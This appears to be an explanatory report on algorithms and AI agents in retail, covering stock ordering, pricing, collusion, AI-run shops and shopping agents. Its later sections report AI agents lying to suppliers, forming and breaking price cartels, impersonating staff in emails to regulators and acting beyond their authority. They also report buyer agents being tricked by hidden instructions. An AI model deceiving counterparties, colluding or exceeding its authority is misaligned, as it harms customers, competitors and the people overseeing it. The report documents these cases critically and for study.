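She should therefore order the quantity q at which F(q) equals Cu / (Cu + Co), here 6/9. This is the two-thirds quantile of demand, the level that demand stays below two times out of three. If demand follows a normal distribution with a mean of 100 and a standard deviation of 20, the quantile is 0.43 standard deviations above the mean, or 108.6, so she should order about 109.

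| Units already in the order | Chance that one more would sell | Expected value of one more |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 50% | £1.50 |
| 109 | 33% | About zero |
| 120 | 16% | −£1.57 |

The lender's threshold in the earlier example came from the same comparison of two costs. The best order often differs from expected demand. With a standard deviation of 40, the manager should order about 117. If a missed sale cost only £1 and a leftover still cost £3, she should order about 87. She would then run out three times in four, which a planner who dislikes empty shelves may find hard to accept.

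Co is lower for goods that keep until the following week. *Deep Inventory Management* (Madeka, Torkkola and colleagues, 2022), a study by Amazon researchers, gives a version of the rule in which the only cost of a leftover is the cost of the money tied up in it. If that is 1% of the £4 purchase price, Co is 4p and the target rises to about 150. The shop also subtracts the stock it already has or has ordered, so with 30 units on the shelf and 40 on their way from the supplier, it orders 80.

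### What the sales records leave out

The rule needs a forecast of demand, but a shop records only sales. If it had 80 units and sold all 80, demand may have been 80 or 130. A program fitted to sales would learn that demand never exceeds the stock and order too little, which would keep recorded sales low. Lenders have a similar problem because they don't find out whether the applicants they refused would have repaid.

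Online shops can partly correct for this because people still look at products that have sold out. Amazon's researchers use page views. If 5% of views normally lead to a purchase and 400 people viewed a sold-out item, the program adds 20 units to the recorded demand. Alibaba, the Chinese e-commerce company, instead extrapolates from the time of day the item ran out.

Cu is also hard to estimate, since nobody knows how many customers a shop lost or whether they will come back. Alibaba therefore judges its ordering program on two measures it can observe: the stockout rate, which is the share of days that end with nothing left, and turnover time, which is the average stock divided by average daily sales. Managers still have to decide how much weight to give each, which indirectly sets the ratio of Cu to Co.

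### Amazon's and Alibaba's ordering programs

The simple rule treats each order separately, but today's order affects how much the shop needs next month, and deliveries take an uncertain number of weeks. Amazon's researchers used reinforcement learning to account for both. They assumed that a retailer's orders don't change what customers want, so they could replay past demand and calculate what any ordering policy would have earned. The fitting procedure then adjusted the policy to earn more.

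On past data, the best learned policy earned 79% as much as an imaginary planner who knew the future. The standard stock rule earned 65%, and the same rule with a simple adjustment for delivery times earned 74%. The adjustment, which uses no reinforcement learning, closed almost two-thirds of the gap between the standard rule and the learned policy.

Madeka and colleagues then ran a live test on 10,000 products for 26 weeks, assigning each at random to the learned policy or to Amazon's existing system. The learned policy reduced stock by about 12% (±6 percentage points), and revenue did not change measurably. The existing system used the stock rule without the adjustment, so we can't tell from the test how much of the reduction required learning.

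Holding less stock isn't always better. *Learning an Inventory Control Policy with General Inventory Arrival Dynamics* (2023) reports three later tests at a large online retailer, each lasting several months. In the first, stock fell by 15.2% with no significant change in the reward, the measure of profit that the program maximises. In the other two, the reward rose by 3.5% and 2.7%, and stock rose by 11.1% and 3.3%.

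Xie, Hao and colleagues (2026) report in *DeepStock* that since October 2025 a single machine-learning program has decided the stock orders for all the products that Alibaba itself sells on its Tmall site, covering more than a million combinations of product and warehouse. Earlier versions needed a separate model for each group of similar products and a team of scientists to maintain the models.

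DeepStock succeeded partly because its designers gave it less freedom. An unrestricted program can place a large order when the warehouse is already full, and engineers need many slow attempts to train it not to. In DeepStock, the learned part sets a target stock level based on past and forecast demand, and a fixed formula subtracts the stock the company already has. Amazon researchers took a similar approach in *Structure-Informed Deep Reinforcement Learning for Inventory Management* (Maggiar, Eisenach and colleagues, 2025), building known features of good ordering policies into the learned policy.

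Alibaba's evidence comes from three comparisons of different quality.

| Period | Compared with | Result |
|---|---|---|
| July 2024 | Other imported products | Turnover time down 9.5 days, stockout rate down 0.83% |
| April 2025 | A simulation of the previous programs | Turnover time down 1 day for imports and 2 days for domestic goods, stockouts unchanged |
| July–August 2025 | The same months of 2024 | Turnover time for imports down about 20% |

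The first result looks the best but is the least representative, because the company chose products with serious stock problems, and some of those might have improved anyway. The third doesn't account for anything else that changed during the year. The second is the most useful, though it relies on a simulation. Alibaba used it to estimate that the company holds 7% less stock, worth about $50 million according to Columbia Business School, and saves about $1.8 million a year in the cost of capital. The simulation compared the system with older programs, some of which also used reinforcement learning, so it doesn't show how the system would compare with people.

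### Alibaba's human buyers

*AI vs. human buyers*, an earlier study by three Alibaba employees and Linwei Xin of the University of Chicago, compared a program with human buyers. Under Alibaba's old system, buyers could ignore the program's advice, but in the new one the program's orders were final. The program and the buyers competed on Tmall from August 2020 to November 2021, according to Chicago Booth's *When Retail Buyers Panic, A.I. Keeps Calm*.

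The program did better with slow-moving goods such as toilet brushes, which took up buyers' time and rarely sold. It also did better when the pandemic disrupted supply. Buyers reacted to shortages by ordering more, yet their products sold out more often. The program had learned from past deliveries that suppliers take longer to fill large orders in a crisis and deliver a smaller share of them. In Xin's example, an order of twice the normal size might take 30% longer to arrive, and the share delivered might be 20% lower.

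By the end of the study, the program was ordering more than half of Tmall's products, and each buyer was responsible for 70% fewer products. Xin thought buyers were still needed for products with frequent promotions, which require coordination with the marketing department, and for talking to suppliers, who sometimes share information that no program has.

### When planners' overrides paid

Two experiments at American car-parts retailers tested the value of such information. In the first, a program listed slow-selling products for each shop to remove from its shelves, and the company's buyers rejected more than half of its choices. The company then ignored the buyers' overrides in randomly chosen shops and followed them in the others. George Mason University's *In an Algorithmic Workplace, How Can Humans Excel?* (2021) reports that the test covered more than 30,000 products and lasted a year.

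*Field Experiment on the Profit Implications of Merchants’ Discretionary Power* (Kesavan and Kushwaha, 2020) found that buyers' overrides of the program's decisions reduced profit by 5.77% overall, but increased it by more than 23% for products that were new to the market. A new part has little sales history for a program to learn from. While cars are under warranty, dealers handle the repairs and buy parts directly from manufacturers, so buyers could ask a manufacturer's sales staff which parts were failing before the retailer had sold any. Most of the products were older, and for those the program's data were better than the buyers' judgment.

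In the second experiment, described in *Profit Implications of Judgmental Adjustments to Forecast Inputs*, merchants could change the program's demand forecast, and the program then made the stocking decision. This arrangement, by contrast, raised profit by 4.92% compared with full automation.

The difference may come from what the merchants could change. A merchant who has heard that a part is failing early can raise the forecast, and the program still weighs the cost of a missed sale against the cost of unsold stock. A merchant who overrules the final decision replaces that calculation as well. Neither experiment compared the two kinds of override directly.

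A correction to a forecast also has to be quite good before it helps at all. If the program's error is ε and the merchant changes the forecast by η, the variance of the new error is

var(ε) + var(η) + 2 cov(ε, η).

Inconsistency in the merchant's changes adds var(η) to the variance of the forecast error. The changes improve the forecast only if they offset the program's errors by more than this, which requires cov(ε, η) to be below −½ var(η). In the experiment, var(η) was 2,361 and the covariance was −2,065, so the changes reduced the variance by about 1,770. If the covariance had been half that size, the changes would have made the forecasts slightly worse, even though the merchants still knew something the program didn't.

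The web appendix by Kesavan, Kushwaha and Steele reports how 24 merchants' changes to forecasts affected accuracy and profit across 17,476 products. The changes cut the average squared error by more than half for new products, which made up only 3% of the total. The merchants also changed about four in five forecasts for established products, but the average error there stayed the same. The fifth of products with the highest gross margins accounted for 97% of the overall gain in profit, and changes to forecasts for some low-margin products reduced profit.

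The retailer could therefore keep nearly all of the benefit by asking merchants to check that fifth and any new products, and leaving the rest to the program. Doctors also override programs with mixed results, but a retailer can measure within a year how an override affected profit.

### How a program sets a price

An automatic pricing program estimates how demand responds to price, chooses a price, observes the sales and updates the estimate. Suppose a shop pays £4 for an item and sold 100 at £10 one week and 130 at £9 the next. A straight line through those two points gives

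sales = 400 − 30 × price.

The weekly profit, (price − 4) × (400 − 30 × price), is highest at £8.67, where the program predicts 140 sales and a profit of £653. It sets that price, but sales are only 128. A new line fitted to all three weeks is less steep, so the program raises the price to about £9.20.

If the second week was sunny, the extra sales may have had nothing to do with the lower price. Real programs use many more inputs, but they can make the same mistake when they learn from past prices. Toy shops, for example, charge more in December and also sell more, so a program that ignored the season could conclude that customers like high prices. The cleanest solution is to vary prices at random across places or customers, so that weather and season affect sales at each price about equally.

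Programs that follow competitors' prices can go wrong even if they don't estimate demand. Caro and Sáez de Tejada Cuenca mention a textbook that reached $23 million on Amazon's site in 2011. The biologist Michael Eisen worked out that one seller's software set its price at 0.998 times the other's, while the second seller's software set its own at 1.27 times the first's. Each round multiplied the prices by about 1.27, so a $100 book would pass $23 million after 52 rounds. These were fixed rules, but a learned program that follows prices could do the same. With either kind of program, a hard limit of $1,000 would have kept the price from rising further.

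People still review many prices. The consultancy BCG, which advises retailers on adopting AI agents, says that price recommendations typically pass through several layers of merchants before they take effect. At the European fashion site Zalando, according to Huelden, Jascisens and colleagues, algorithms price the vast majority of products, and managers then monitor the results and override some of the prices.

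### Zara's markdowns

The fashion retailer Zara has 10 to 12 weeks at the end of each season to clear its remaining clothes. Since 2008, a program has forecast demand and recommended the prices that would bring in the most revenue, but a manager in each country makes the final decision every week about which prices to cut. The program works within fixed rules. For example, a price can't go back up during the sale, and a top that used to cost more than another can't become cheaper than it.

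Zara's program for recommending clearance prices raised clearance revenue by 5.8% in a pilot in two countries. Zara expected its managers to follow the recommendations because it paid them in proportion to revenue. Caro and Sáez de Tejada Cuenca (2023) found in *Believing in Analytics* that, during the 2010 winter sales, managers accepted 61.0% of recommendations in countries where Zara owned the shops and 46.4% in countries with franchises.

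When managers deviated, they usually set a lower price. The median recommendation was no markdown, while the median markdown they chose was about 20%. They were still following the old practice of cutting a price whenever the stock seemed likely to outlast the sale. But selling everything doesn't always earn the most. If a shop can sell 70 of 100 coats at £50 or all 100 at £30, the higher price brings in £3,500 instead of £3,000, even if the shop throws away the 30 unsold coats.

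Managers were 2.3% more likely to deviate from the advice for each additional week that the stock was likely to last. In the countries with Zara's own shops, they were also 6.8% more likely to deviate for each additional price they had to set. Those managers used to merge products into fewer price groups to save work, and apparently continued to do so. Franchise managers had a weak tendency to accept more advice when they had more prices to set.

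Zara first showed managers the program's revenue forecast, which had no significant effect on how often they followed its advice. It then added a reference point so that they could tell whether the forecast was good. Together, the two changes raised acceptance in franchise countries by 9.5 percentage points. Higher acceptance is useful only if the advice is good, and the pilot suggests that it was on average. Some managers may still have been right to deviate, as the car-parts buyers were with new products.

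### Programs that learn to keep prices high

In simulated markets, pricing programs can learn to keep prices high without any agreement, much as the trading programs in the previous section learned to trade less aggressively.

The best-known demonstration is *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion*, by Calvano, Calzolari, Denicolò and Pastorello (2020). Two programs sell similar products in a simulated market and can each choose from 15 prices. Each program remembers both prices from the previous round. That gives 225 possible situations, and it keeps an estimate of the long-run profit from each price in each one. After every round, it updates the estimate for the price it has just used:

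new estimate = (1 − α) × old estimate + α × (profit + δ × best estimate for the next round).

Here α is the speed of learning, and δ, set to 0.95, is the weight on future profits. With α = 0.1, an old estimate of 5.0, a profit of 0.3 and a best next estimate of 6.0, the new estimate is 5.1. Like the trading programs, the pricing programs sometimes experiment, but less often over time.

The two pricing programs typically ended up with profits 70% to 90% of the way from the competitive level to the monopoly level. When the researchers forced one program to cut its price, the other cut its price too, and both returned to high prices over the next few rounds. The initial cut was therefore usually unprofitable, though nobody had programmed the sellers to punish price cuts. With three sellers, the profit figure fell to 64%, and with four it fell to 56%.

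Evidence from real markets is harder to get. Assad, Clark, Ershov and Xu (2024), in *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition*, studied German petrol stations, which have to report every price change to the government. Pricing software became widely available there in 2017. Because the researchers didn't know which stations had bought it, they looked for ones that suddenly began to change prices more often and respond faster to competitors. Where two stations competed only with each other, margins did not change if one adopted the software. If both did, margins rose by 28%, according to a 2020 draft. The increase began about a year after both had adopted it, which is consistent with the programs taking time to learn.

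Den Boer, Meylahn and Schinkel (2022) object in *Artificial Collusion* that programs in the simulations take too many rounds to learn, an objection that also applies to trading programs. At one price change every five minutes, 500,000 rounds would take nearly five years. Companies could train programs in a simulation first, but they would then face real competitors that behave differently.

Asker, Fershtman and Pakes (2024), in *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence Design on Pricing*, show that the prices programs set depend on how they learn. A program that updates its estimate of earnings only for the price it has just used can stay stuck at a high price. If it also works out what the other prices would have earned, prices fall close to the competitive level. As in trading, a firm has a reason to buy the program that makes this extra calculation, although it may earn less once its competitors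 have it too.

High prices can also have a simpler cause. Brown and MacKay (2023), in *Competition in Pricing Algorithms*, show that if one shop's software can undercut a slower competitor within minutes, the competitor has little reason to cut its price. Both prices then stay high even if the software has not learned to punish price cuts. This explains the German stations less well, because margins there did not change when only one station had the software. However, the German study cannot rule out that suppliers designed the software to avoid price wars, because nobody has seen its rules.

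Language models weaken the objection about speed. In *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models* (2024), Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer had copies of GPT-4 set prices in a market like Calvano's. Prices rose well above the competitive level within a few hundred rounds. The wording of the instructions made a large difference, with higher prices when the researchers asked the model to avoid anything that would undermine profits than when they added that undercutting a competitor usually increases sales. Neither version mentioned collusion, but the model's written plans often mentioned avoiding a price war.

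GPT-4 is now an old model, and a simulated market with two sellers and steady demand is much simpler than a real one. The experiment still matters for companies, because a manager could write such an instruction without intending to collude.

Since January 2026, California's AB 325 has restricted the use of pricing software that several competitors share and that draws on competitors' data. The law bars companies from using such software as part of an agreement to restrain trade, and from coercing others to adopt the prices it recommends. It does not seem to cover programs that learn separately and without any agreement, like those in the simulations.

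### Instacart's price tests

Online shops can charge two people different prices for the same item at the same moment. They may set the prices at random to learn how demand responds, or use personal data to charge each person what they are likely to accept, and shoppers can't tell which is happening.

In December 2025, Consumer Reports, Groundwork Collaborative and More Perfect Union published a test of prices on Instacart, an American grocery delivery service. More than 400 volunteers looked up the same items from the same shops at the same time. About three-quarters of the items had more than one price, and the highest was up to 23% above the lowest. The cost of a whole basket varied by about 7%. The organisations estimated that the price differences could cost a family of four about $1,200 a year, but that assumes the family always gets the expensive basket.

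Instacart said that retailers chose the prices and that the tests were random and did not use personal data. The investigation did not show otherwise. Later that month, after criticism from politicians and reports of a federal investigation, the company stopped retailers from running such tests on its platform.

Random price tests can eventually lead to a better price for everybody, but the customers who pay more during them haven't agreed to take part. Prices based on personal data can help some customers and hurt others.

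| The most each will pay | Best single price | Profit | With personal prices | Profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| £12 and £7 | £12, and one buys | £8 | Both buy, at £12 and £7 | £11 |
| £12 and £9 | £9, and both buy | £10 | Both buy, at £12 and £9 | £13 |

In the first case, the second customer can now afford the item and nobody pays more. In the second, one customer pays £3 more and neither gains anything. The shop earns £3 more in both cases, so its profits don't show whether its customers are better off.

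### Disclosure and prohibition

In New York, a company that uses a customer's personal data to set her price must display the notice "This price was set by an algorithm using your personal data". The state began to enforce this law in November 2025, after a federal judge dismissed a challenge by the National Retail Federation. The penalty is up to $1,000 for each violation. Since May 2022, EU law has also required online sellers to tell consumers when automated decision-making has personalised a price.

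A shopper can't tell from a notice whether she is paying more or less than other people, so she still has to compare prices elsewhere. The New York law also wouldn't apply to random tests like Instacart's if the company's description of them is accurate.

Maryland passed a stricter law in 2026, which since 1 October has banned large food shops and delivery services from using shoppers' personal data to charge them more. The ban may be hard to enforce, because a shop can raise its list price and give personal discounts to most of its customers. To detect this, an investigator would have to see the program's inputs, or run a test like the one on Instacart with volunteers whose data differ in known ways.

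### Zillow Offers

Zillow, an American property website, used a pricing model to decide how much to pay for houses, which it bought with its own and borrowed money, repaired and resold. It started this business, Zillow Offers, in 2018 and announced in November 2021 that it would close Zillow Offers. It wrote down the value of its houses by $304 million in one quarter, expected further losses in the next, and cut about 25% of its staff.

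Zillow's chief executive, Rich Barton, blamed the difficulty of forecasting house prices several months ahead, which was a real weakness of the model. Errors in stock forecasts for thousands of different products partly cancel out, but a wrong forecast of the housing market affects every house at once. If a company expects prices to rise by 4% before it resells and they stay flat, it loses $12,000 on each $300,000 house.

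A model that is right on average can also lose money because owners choose which offers to accept. Suppose half of its offers are $15,000 too high and half are $15,000 too low. If owners accept 80% of the high offers and 20% of the low ones, the company overpays by an average of $9,000 on the houses it buys. The developers would miss this if they tested the model on all houses instead of only those whose owners accepted.

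Zillow's managers decided how much money to risk on these forecasts. The company bought 9,680 houses in the third quarter of 2021, up from 3,805 in the second. In the example of flat prices, the same forecasting error costs a company $12 million if it owns 1,000 houses and $120 million if it owns 10,000. Zillow also bought houses faster than it could repair and sell them, and had to stop making new offers in October because of the backlog. Holding a house for longer makes a forecast of its resale price less reliable.

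Shareholders who sued Zillow allege that managers also raised offers above the model's estimates in order to buy more houses. If so, some of the overpayment was due to managers rather than the model. To work out how much, an investigator would need the model's original estimate for each house, the offer Zillow made and the price it received on resale. Managers would be responsible for the difference between the estimate and the offer, while the model's error would be the difference between the estimate and the resale price, after accounting for repairs and selling costs.

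A strict cap on the number of unsold houses would have limited both kinds of loss. Opendoor, a competitor that stayed in the business, lost about $1.4 billion in 2022 after mortgage rates rose and the housing market weakened, so more disciplined offers would not have removed the risk of owning thousands of houses at once.

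## AI agents that run shops or buy for customers

An AI agent that runs a shop works towards a broad goal stated in words, such as making a profit, whereas an ordering program outputs a quantity and a pricing program outputs a price. The agent uses the same language model for every step, which might include reading a customer's request, finding a supplier, negotiating by email, setting a price and answering a complaint. A mistake in one step carries over into the next. Customers and suppliers can also talk an agent into a bad deal, which they can't do to a formula for stock levels.

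### Project Vend

In early 2025 Anthropic and Andon Labs, a company that tests AI agents by giving them businesses to run, put an agent in charge of a small shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office. The shop was a fridge, some baskets and a tablet for payment. According to Anthropic's *Project Vend*, the agent, nicknamed Claudius, ran on Claude Sonnet 3.7. It could search the web, keep notes and talk to customers on the office chat system. It chose what to stock and when to reorder, and set prices itself. Andon Labs' staff filled the shelves and played the wholesaler without telling the agent, and its emails reached no one outside the experiment.

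In *Project Vend*, Willison quotes some of the agent's instructions, which told it not to order much more than 30 of any product. This kind of instruction is weaker than a hard limit because a language model can fail to follow it.

The shop lost money. Its largest loss came from metal cubes, which employees began requesting as a joke. The agent quoted prices without checking what the cubes cost and sold them for less than it had paid. When a customer offered $100 for six cans of a soft drink that cost $15 online, the agent only promised to keep the request in mind. For a while it told customers to send payments to an account that did not exist. It also offered Anthropic employees a 25% discount, although they made up nearly all of its customers. After an employee pointed this out, the agent announced the end of discount codes but was offering them again within days.

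Anthropic's second *Project Vend* report (2025) covers a later phase with newer models and better tools. The agent could now see what each item had cost and collect payment before ordering. It still could not pay suppliers, a restriction meant to ensure that it checked with a person before every purchase. Loss-making weeks became rare, and the business expanded to New York and London.

Anthropic attributes much of the improvement to a rule that the agent must research the price and delivery time before answering a request. That is plausible, but the models and tools also changed during the same months, and employees grew tired of haggling, so the results don't show how much each contributed.

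Anthropic also added a second agent as chief executive, to approve the first one's financial decisions. Discounts fell by about 80%, but refunds tripled and store credits doubled. The second agent approved nearly 90% of requests for lenient treatment. It was a poor reviewer because it ran on the same model as the agent it supervised and had many of the same weaknesses.

People had to stop several of the agents' plans:

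- They were ready to sign a contract fixing the price of onions for January, which a US law of 1958 forbids.
- Claudius offered an employee a job as a security guard for $10 an hour, which is below California's minimum wage, and it had no authority to hire anyone.
- It accepted an unsupported claim about a vote and announced that a member of staff was now the chief executive.

Reporters at the Wall Street Journal persuaded the AI agent running their vending machine to give away its entire stock, according to Slashdot's *A Visit to San Francisco's AI-run Store* (2026).

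The measurements support the claim that an agent could run a small shop without losing money in most weeks, in an office full of colleagues and with a person involved in every purchase. Anthropic's conclusions went further. It concluded from the first phase that AI middle managers are "plausibly on the horizon", and from the second that agents are close to running businesses by themselves. It says the agents still needed a great deal of human support, but doesn't quantify it.

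### A shop in San Francisco and a café in Stockholm

In 2026 Andon Labs moved on to businesses open to the public. Luna, an agent that also runs on a Claude model, manages Andon Market, a gift shop in San Francisco. Observer's *Meet Luna, an A.I. Agent Managing a Brick-and-Mortar Store* (2026) reports that Andon Labs signed a three-year lease at $7,500 a month and gave Luna $100,000, a credit card and two human employees to manage. At these businesses, a lead agent directs other agents that handle purchasing, customers and deliveries, according to Fortune (2026).

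People kept some powers over staff. Andon Labs is the legal employer, and its people sort out a worker's pay if the agent cancels a shift, according to *У Сан-Франциско запрацював магазин, яким керує штучний інтелект*, bzh.life's Ukrainian summary of a Bloomberg report. By late April the shop had lost about $13,000. The agent had ordered too many kinds of scented candle and scheduled too few staff for busy weekends.

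Luna estimated that the shop needed to take in about $500 a day to break even. If that means sales, it looks too low. Rent alone is $250 a day. With one attendant working eight hours at $20 an hour, and goods that cost half their selling price, the shop would need sales of (250 + 160) / 0.5 = $820 a day. The shop was still losing money in September.

In August, the AI store manager Luna dismissed an employee who had been late for 17 of 23 shifts. Stan (2026), in *An AI store manager just fired its first human worker*, reports that the agent had forgotten its own policy and needed a reminder to apply it. Many human managers would have dismissed the same worker, probably sooner, but an agent that forgets its rules could treat two employees differently for the same offence without anyone intending it.

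Andon Labs' café in Stockholm is run by Mona, an AI agent that uses Google's Gemini. *Our AI started a cafe in Stockholm* (Willison, 2026) reports that Mona ordered 120 eggs for a kitchen without a stove, and 22.5 kg of canned tomatoes to replace the fresh ones in sandwiches. More seriously, Mona emailed city regulators under the names of two employees, according to PYMNTS's *Andon Labs Handed an AI a Café and Business Boomed*. The boom in that title refers to sales of 44,000 kronor (under $5,000) in two weeks.

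The café's balance fell from 300,000 kronor in mid-March to 18,486 (about $1,700) in June, according to Nextgov's *Meet Mona, the AI Who Runs a Stockholm Coffee Shop* (2026). The café opened only in mid-April, and Daily Sabah's *Meet Mona* (2026) reports that less than $5,000 of the budget remained by May. Most of the money was therefore spent in the first weeks, and some of it probably paid for equipment and other one-off costs, so the drop makes the daily business look worse than it was.

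Andon Labs' founders say they run these businesses to find out how much autonomy an AI can responsibly have, and that failures are useful to them. The errors are informative, but the losses are harder to interpret because many new shops and cafés also lose money in their first months under human managers, and neither business has a matching human-run one to compare it with.

### A simulated year of vending

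Simulations allow fairer comparisons between models. In Andon Labs' *Vending-Bench 2*, each model starts with $500 and a simulated vending machine, and has a year to make as much money as it can. It pays a fee of $2 a day and must find suppliers and negotiate with them by email. Some suppliers try to cheat it, deliveries arrive late, and customers demand refunds. The model's score is its bank balance at the end.

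Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026) gives the latest results, from September.

| Model | Average final balance | Lied to suppliers? |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | $15,515 | No |
| GPT-6 Sol | $14,428 | Yes |
| Claude Opus 5 | $11,182 | Yes |
| Grok 4.7 | $10,537 | Yes |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | $9,235 | Yes |

Every model in the table made a profit, but each score is an average of only five or six runs. The margin of error for Opus 5 is about $2,100, so its lead over Opus 5.5 may be chance. According to Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2*, Andon Labs estimates that a good human strategy could earn about $63,000, though this figure doesn't come from a person playing. The best model earned a quarter of that.

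Andon Labs counts a false statement as a lie only if the model had the true figure in front of it or its written reasoning shows that it made the figure up. In one case, Opus 5.5 multiplied the prices it had paid its previous supplier by about 0.79 and told a new supplier that the previous one had charged these lower prices. Lying doesn't seem necessary for a high score, since the most profitable model never lied.

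In another version of the test, several agents run competing machines at the same location and can email one another. GPT-5.6 Sol proposed a minimum price and then undercut it, according to Vending Times' *AI models collude, break deals in simulated vending competition* (2026). Inc. Russia reports that the minimum was $2.15 for a drink that cost $1.50, and that the model immediately charged $2.14. Opus 5 proposed or joined price cartels in all six of its games and broke 11 agreements. Unlike the simpler pricing programs in the previous section, which kept prices high without communicating, these agents made explicit written agreements that would be illegal between real companies.

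Opus 5.5 considered collusion about thirty times and rejected it each time, so a new version can behave quite differently from the last. The models also recognised the test as a simulation, and their instructions said only the final balance counted. A company that gives a real agent a similar instruction has reason to worry about the same behaviour, but the test can't show how often it would occur.

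### A delegated purchase, step by step

An agent can also act for the buyer. For example, a customer might ask a shopping agent for size 6 running shoes, for no more than £80, by Friday.

1. The agent turns her request into conditions it can check, and may ask about anything missing, such as the width.
2. It searches several shops, either by reading their web pages or through a connection that a shop provides for agents.
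3. It compares the shoes it finds and picks a pair.
4. It gets permission to pay. It can show her the basket and wait, which is review before effect, or rely on permission she gave in advance.
5. It sends the order and a payment credential to the shop, and her bank approves or refuses the payment.
6. If the shoes don't fit, she or the agent asks for a refund. UK shoppers can usually cancel an online order within 14 days of delivery, but not a concert ticket or a hotel booking for a fixed date.

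A spending mandate is permission given in advance. In the Agent Payments Protocol, which Google published in September 2025, a mandate is a digital record with the customer's cryptographic signature. If the customer is present, she signs the exact basket and price. If she isn't, the agent relies on conditions she signed earlier, such as the type of product, the maximum price and an expiry date. The bank also receives a record showing that an agent took part.

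The signature lets a shop check that the mandate is genuine. Her phone combines a secret key with the text of the mandate to produce a code, and the shop tests the code with a matching public key. If somebody changes £80 to £800, the test fails. The shop must also check that the order meets the conditions and that the agent hasn't already used the mandate. Visa's Trusted Agent Protocol, also from 2025, instead helps a shop tell an approved agent from an unknown bot, by having agents sign their requests to the shop's website.

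A price cap is a hard limit if the payment software enforces it outside the language model. Hidden instructions on a web page then can't raise an £80 cap, but they may still get the agent to spend the full £80 on the wrong pair of shoes. Like a bank's payment agent, the shopping agent also needs a limit on its total spending. A valid signature from the customer proves only that she accepted the conditions, which the agent still meets if it pays £79 for shoes that another shop sells for £60.

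### What shopping agents prefer

Microsoft researchers tested agents' choices in Magentic Marketplace, a simulated market they released in November 2025. In a typical experiment, 100 customer agents ordered meals or home repairs from 300 business agents. The models included GPT-4o, GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash. All of them tended to accept the first offer, so replying quickly helped a business 10 to 30 times as much as making a better offer.

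If three shops would sell the same item for £50, £55 and £60, and their replies arrive in random order, an agent that accepts the first offer pays £55 on average. Waiting for all three and choosing the lowest price would save an average of £5. If many customers used agents that accept the first offer, shops would have more reason to answer quickly than to cut their prices.

The researchers then had some businesses use fake credentials or hidden instructions. Claude Sonnet 4 resisted these attacks, while GPT-4o and some smaller open models could be tricked into sending all their payments to the dishonest businesses.

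*What Is Your AI Agent Buying?* (Allouah, Besbes and colleagues, 2025) tested AI models as shoppers in a mock online shop, randomly varying each product's position, price, rating and labels. The models, which included Claude Sonnet 4, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, all favoured the top row of the page but preferred different columns. They were less likely to choose a product with a "sponsored" label and more likely to choose one that the shop endorsed. Like people, they preferred lower prices and better ratings, but the strength of these preferences varied widely between models. Sellers could gain a much larger share of sales by making small changes to a product's description to appeal to the agents.

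All these models are more than a year old, and newer ones may have different biases. The models favor different columns, which suggests that a seller can't rely on one best position and that a customer who switches models may get different shoes. Developers can reduce position bias fairly easily by shuffling the products before giving them to the agent, or by repeating the request several times with the products in different orders and keeping the most frequent choice. Neither method protects against product descriptions written to influence the model's choice.

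### Amazon against Perplexity

An agent that buys from a shop may need to use the customer's account there, and the shop may object. The AI company Perplexity makes a browser, Comet, whose assistant can shop on Amazon while the customer is logged in. The assistant takes screenshots of the page and sends them to Perplexity's servers, which return instructions on where to go next, according to the court opinion quoted in ChatGPT Is Eating the World's *9th Circuit reverses injunction* (2026).

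Before Perplexity released Comet, Amazon had told the company that it did not authorise such tools in its store. According to Ropes & Gray's *Tool or Intruder* (2026), Perplexity declined to have the assistant send an identifying label that would have let Amazon recognise and block it. Amazon sued Perplexity in November 2025 under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, a federal law against unauthorised access to computers, and a similar Californian law.

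Amazon argues that a company that shops on its site for other people should do so openly and accept a refusal. It called Perplexity's assistant "a textbook violation" of the law, according to *Amazon Urges 9th Circ. To Uphold Block On Perplexity AI Bot* (Konnath, 2026). Perplexity replies that the assistant works for the customer, who may use her own account with any help she likes, and that Amazon wants to keep showing her advertisements. Both sides have a commercial interest. Amazon could lose advertising income if agents avoid sponsored products, as they did in the mock shop.

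The first judge sided with Amazon in March 2026. Engadget's *Amazon wins a temporary injunction against Perplexity's Comet browser* reports that she found strong evidence Comet entered accounts with the customer's permission but without Amazon's. She ordered Perplexity to stop while the case continued, but the appeal court suspended her order and then cancelled it on 4 August.

Wilson Sonsini's *Ninth Circuit Addresses CFAA and Agentic AI Tools in Groundbreaking Decision* (2026) describes the Perplexity decision as the first ruling by a federal appeal court on agents and the computer-fraud law. The judges concluded that Perplexity probably doesn't "access" Amazon's computers. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Ninth Circuit Vacates Injunction Against Perplexity’s AI Agents* summarises the decision as finding that the customer accesses them, using Perplexity's tool. In the judges' view,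 Amazon's refusal to give Perplexity permission therefore doesn't matter under this law. The institute had urged the court to reject Amazon's broader reading of the law.

That reasoning depends on the assistant running in a browser on the customer's own computer and relying on her directions. A court might see an agent differently if it logged in from its maker's servers and shopped unsupervised. The judges limited their ruling to the facts before them and left open whether agents' makers could be liable under other laws, according to Retail Insight Network.

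The ruling concerns only the temporary order, so Amazon can still pursue the lawsuit. It can also keep trying to detect and block the assistant. Signed identities like Visa's would help shops recognise honest agents, but an agent's maker has little reason to adopt them for a shop that would use them to block the agent.

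## What human review adds

Suppose a program makes 1,000 decisions and gets 50 of them wrong. A reviewer checks every decision. She catches 40% of the errors but wrongly changes 2% of the correct decisions.

| | Program alone | After review |
|---|---|---|
| Program's errors that remain | 50 | 30 |
| Correct decisions that the reviewer spoils | 0 | 19 |
| Total errors | 50 | 49 |

The final error rate is 4.9%. If each review costs £40, as at the lender in the earlier examples, the organisation pays £40,000 to make one fewer mistake.

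If e is the program's error rate, c the share of errors that the reviewer catches and w the share of correct decisions that she wrongly changes, the final error rate is

e(1 − c) + (1 − e)w.

Review lowers the error rate only if c/w is greater than (1 − e)/e. At a 5% error rate, the reviewer has to be more than 19 times as likely to change a wrong decision as a right one. Her ratio is 20, so she lowers the error rate only slightly. If the program erred in 20% of cases, she would cut the rate to 13.6%. If it erred in 1%, she would raise the rate to about 2.6%. A more accurate program therefore needs a reviewer who is more careful about changing its decisions.

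| Change to the review | Final error rate |
|---|---|
| None | 4.9% |
| She catches 60% of the errors | 3.9% |
| She wrongly changes only 1% of correct decisions | 3.95% |
| She reviews only the 200 riskiest cases, which contain 40 of the 50 errors | 3.7% |

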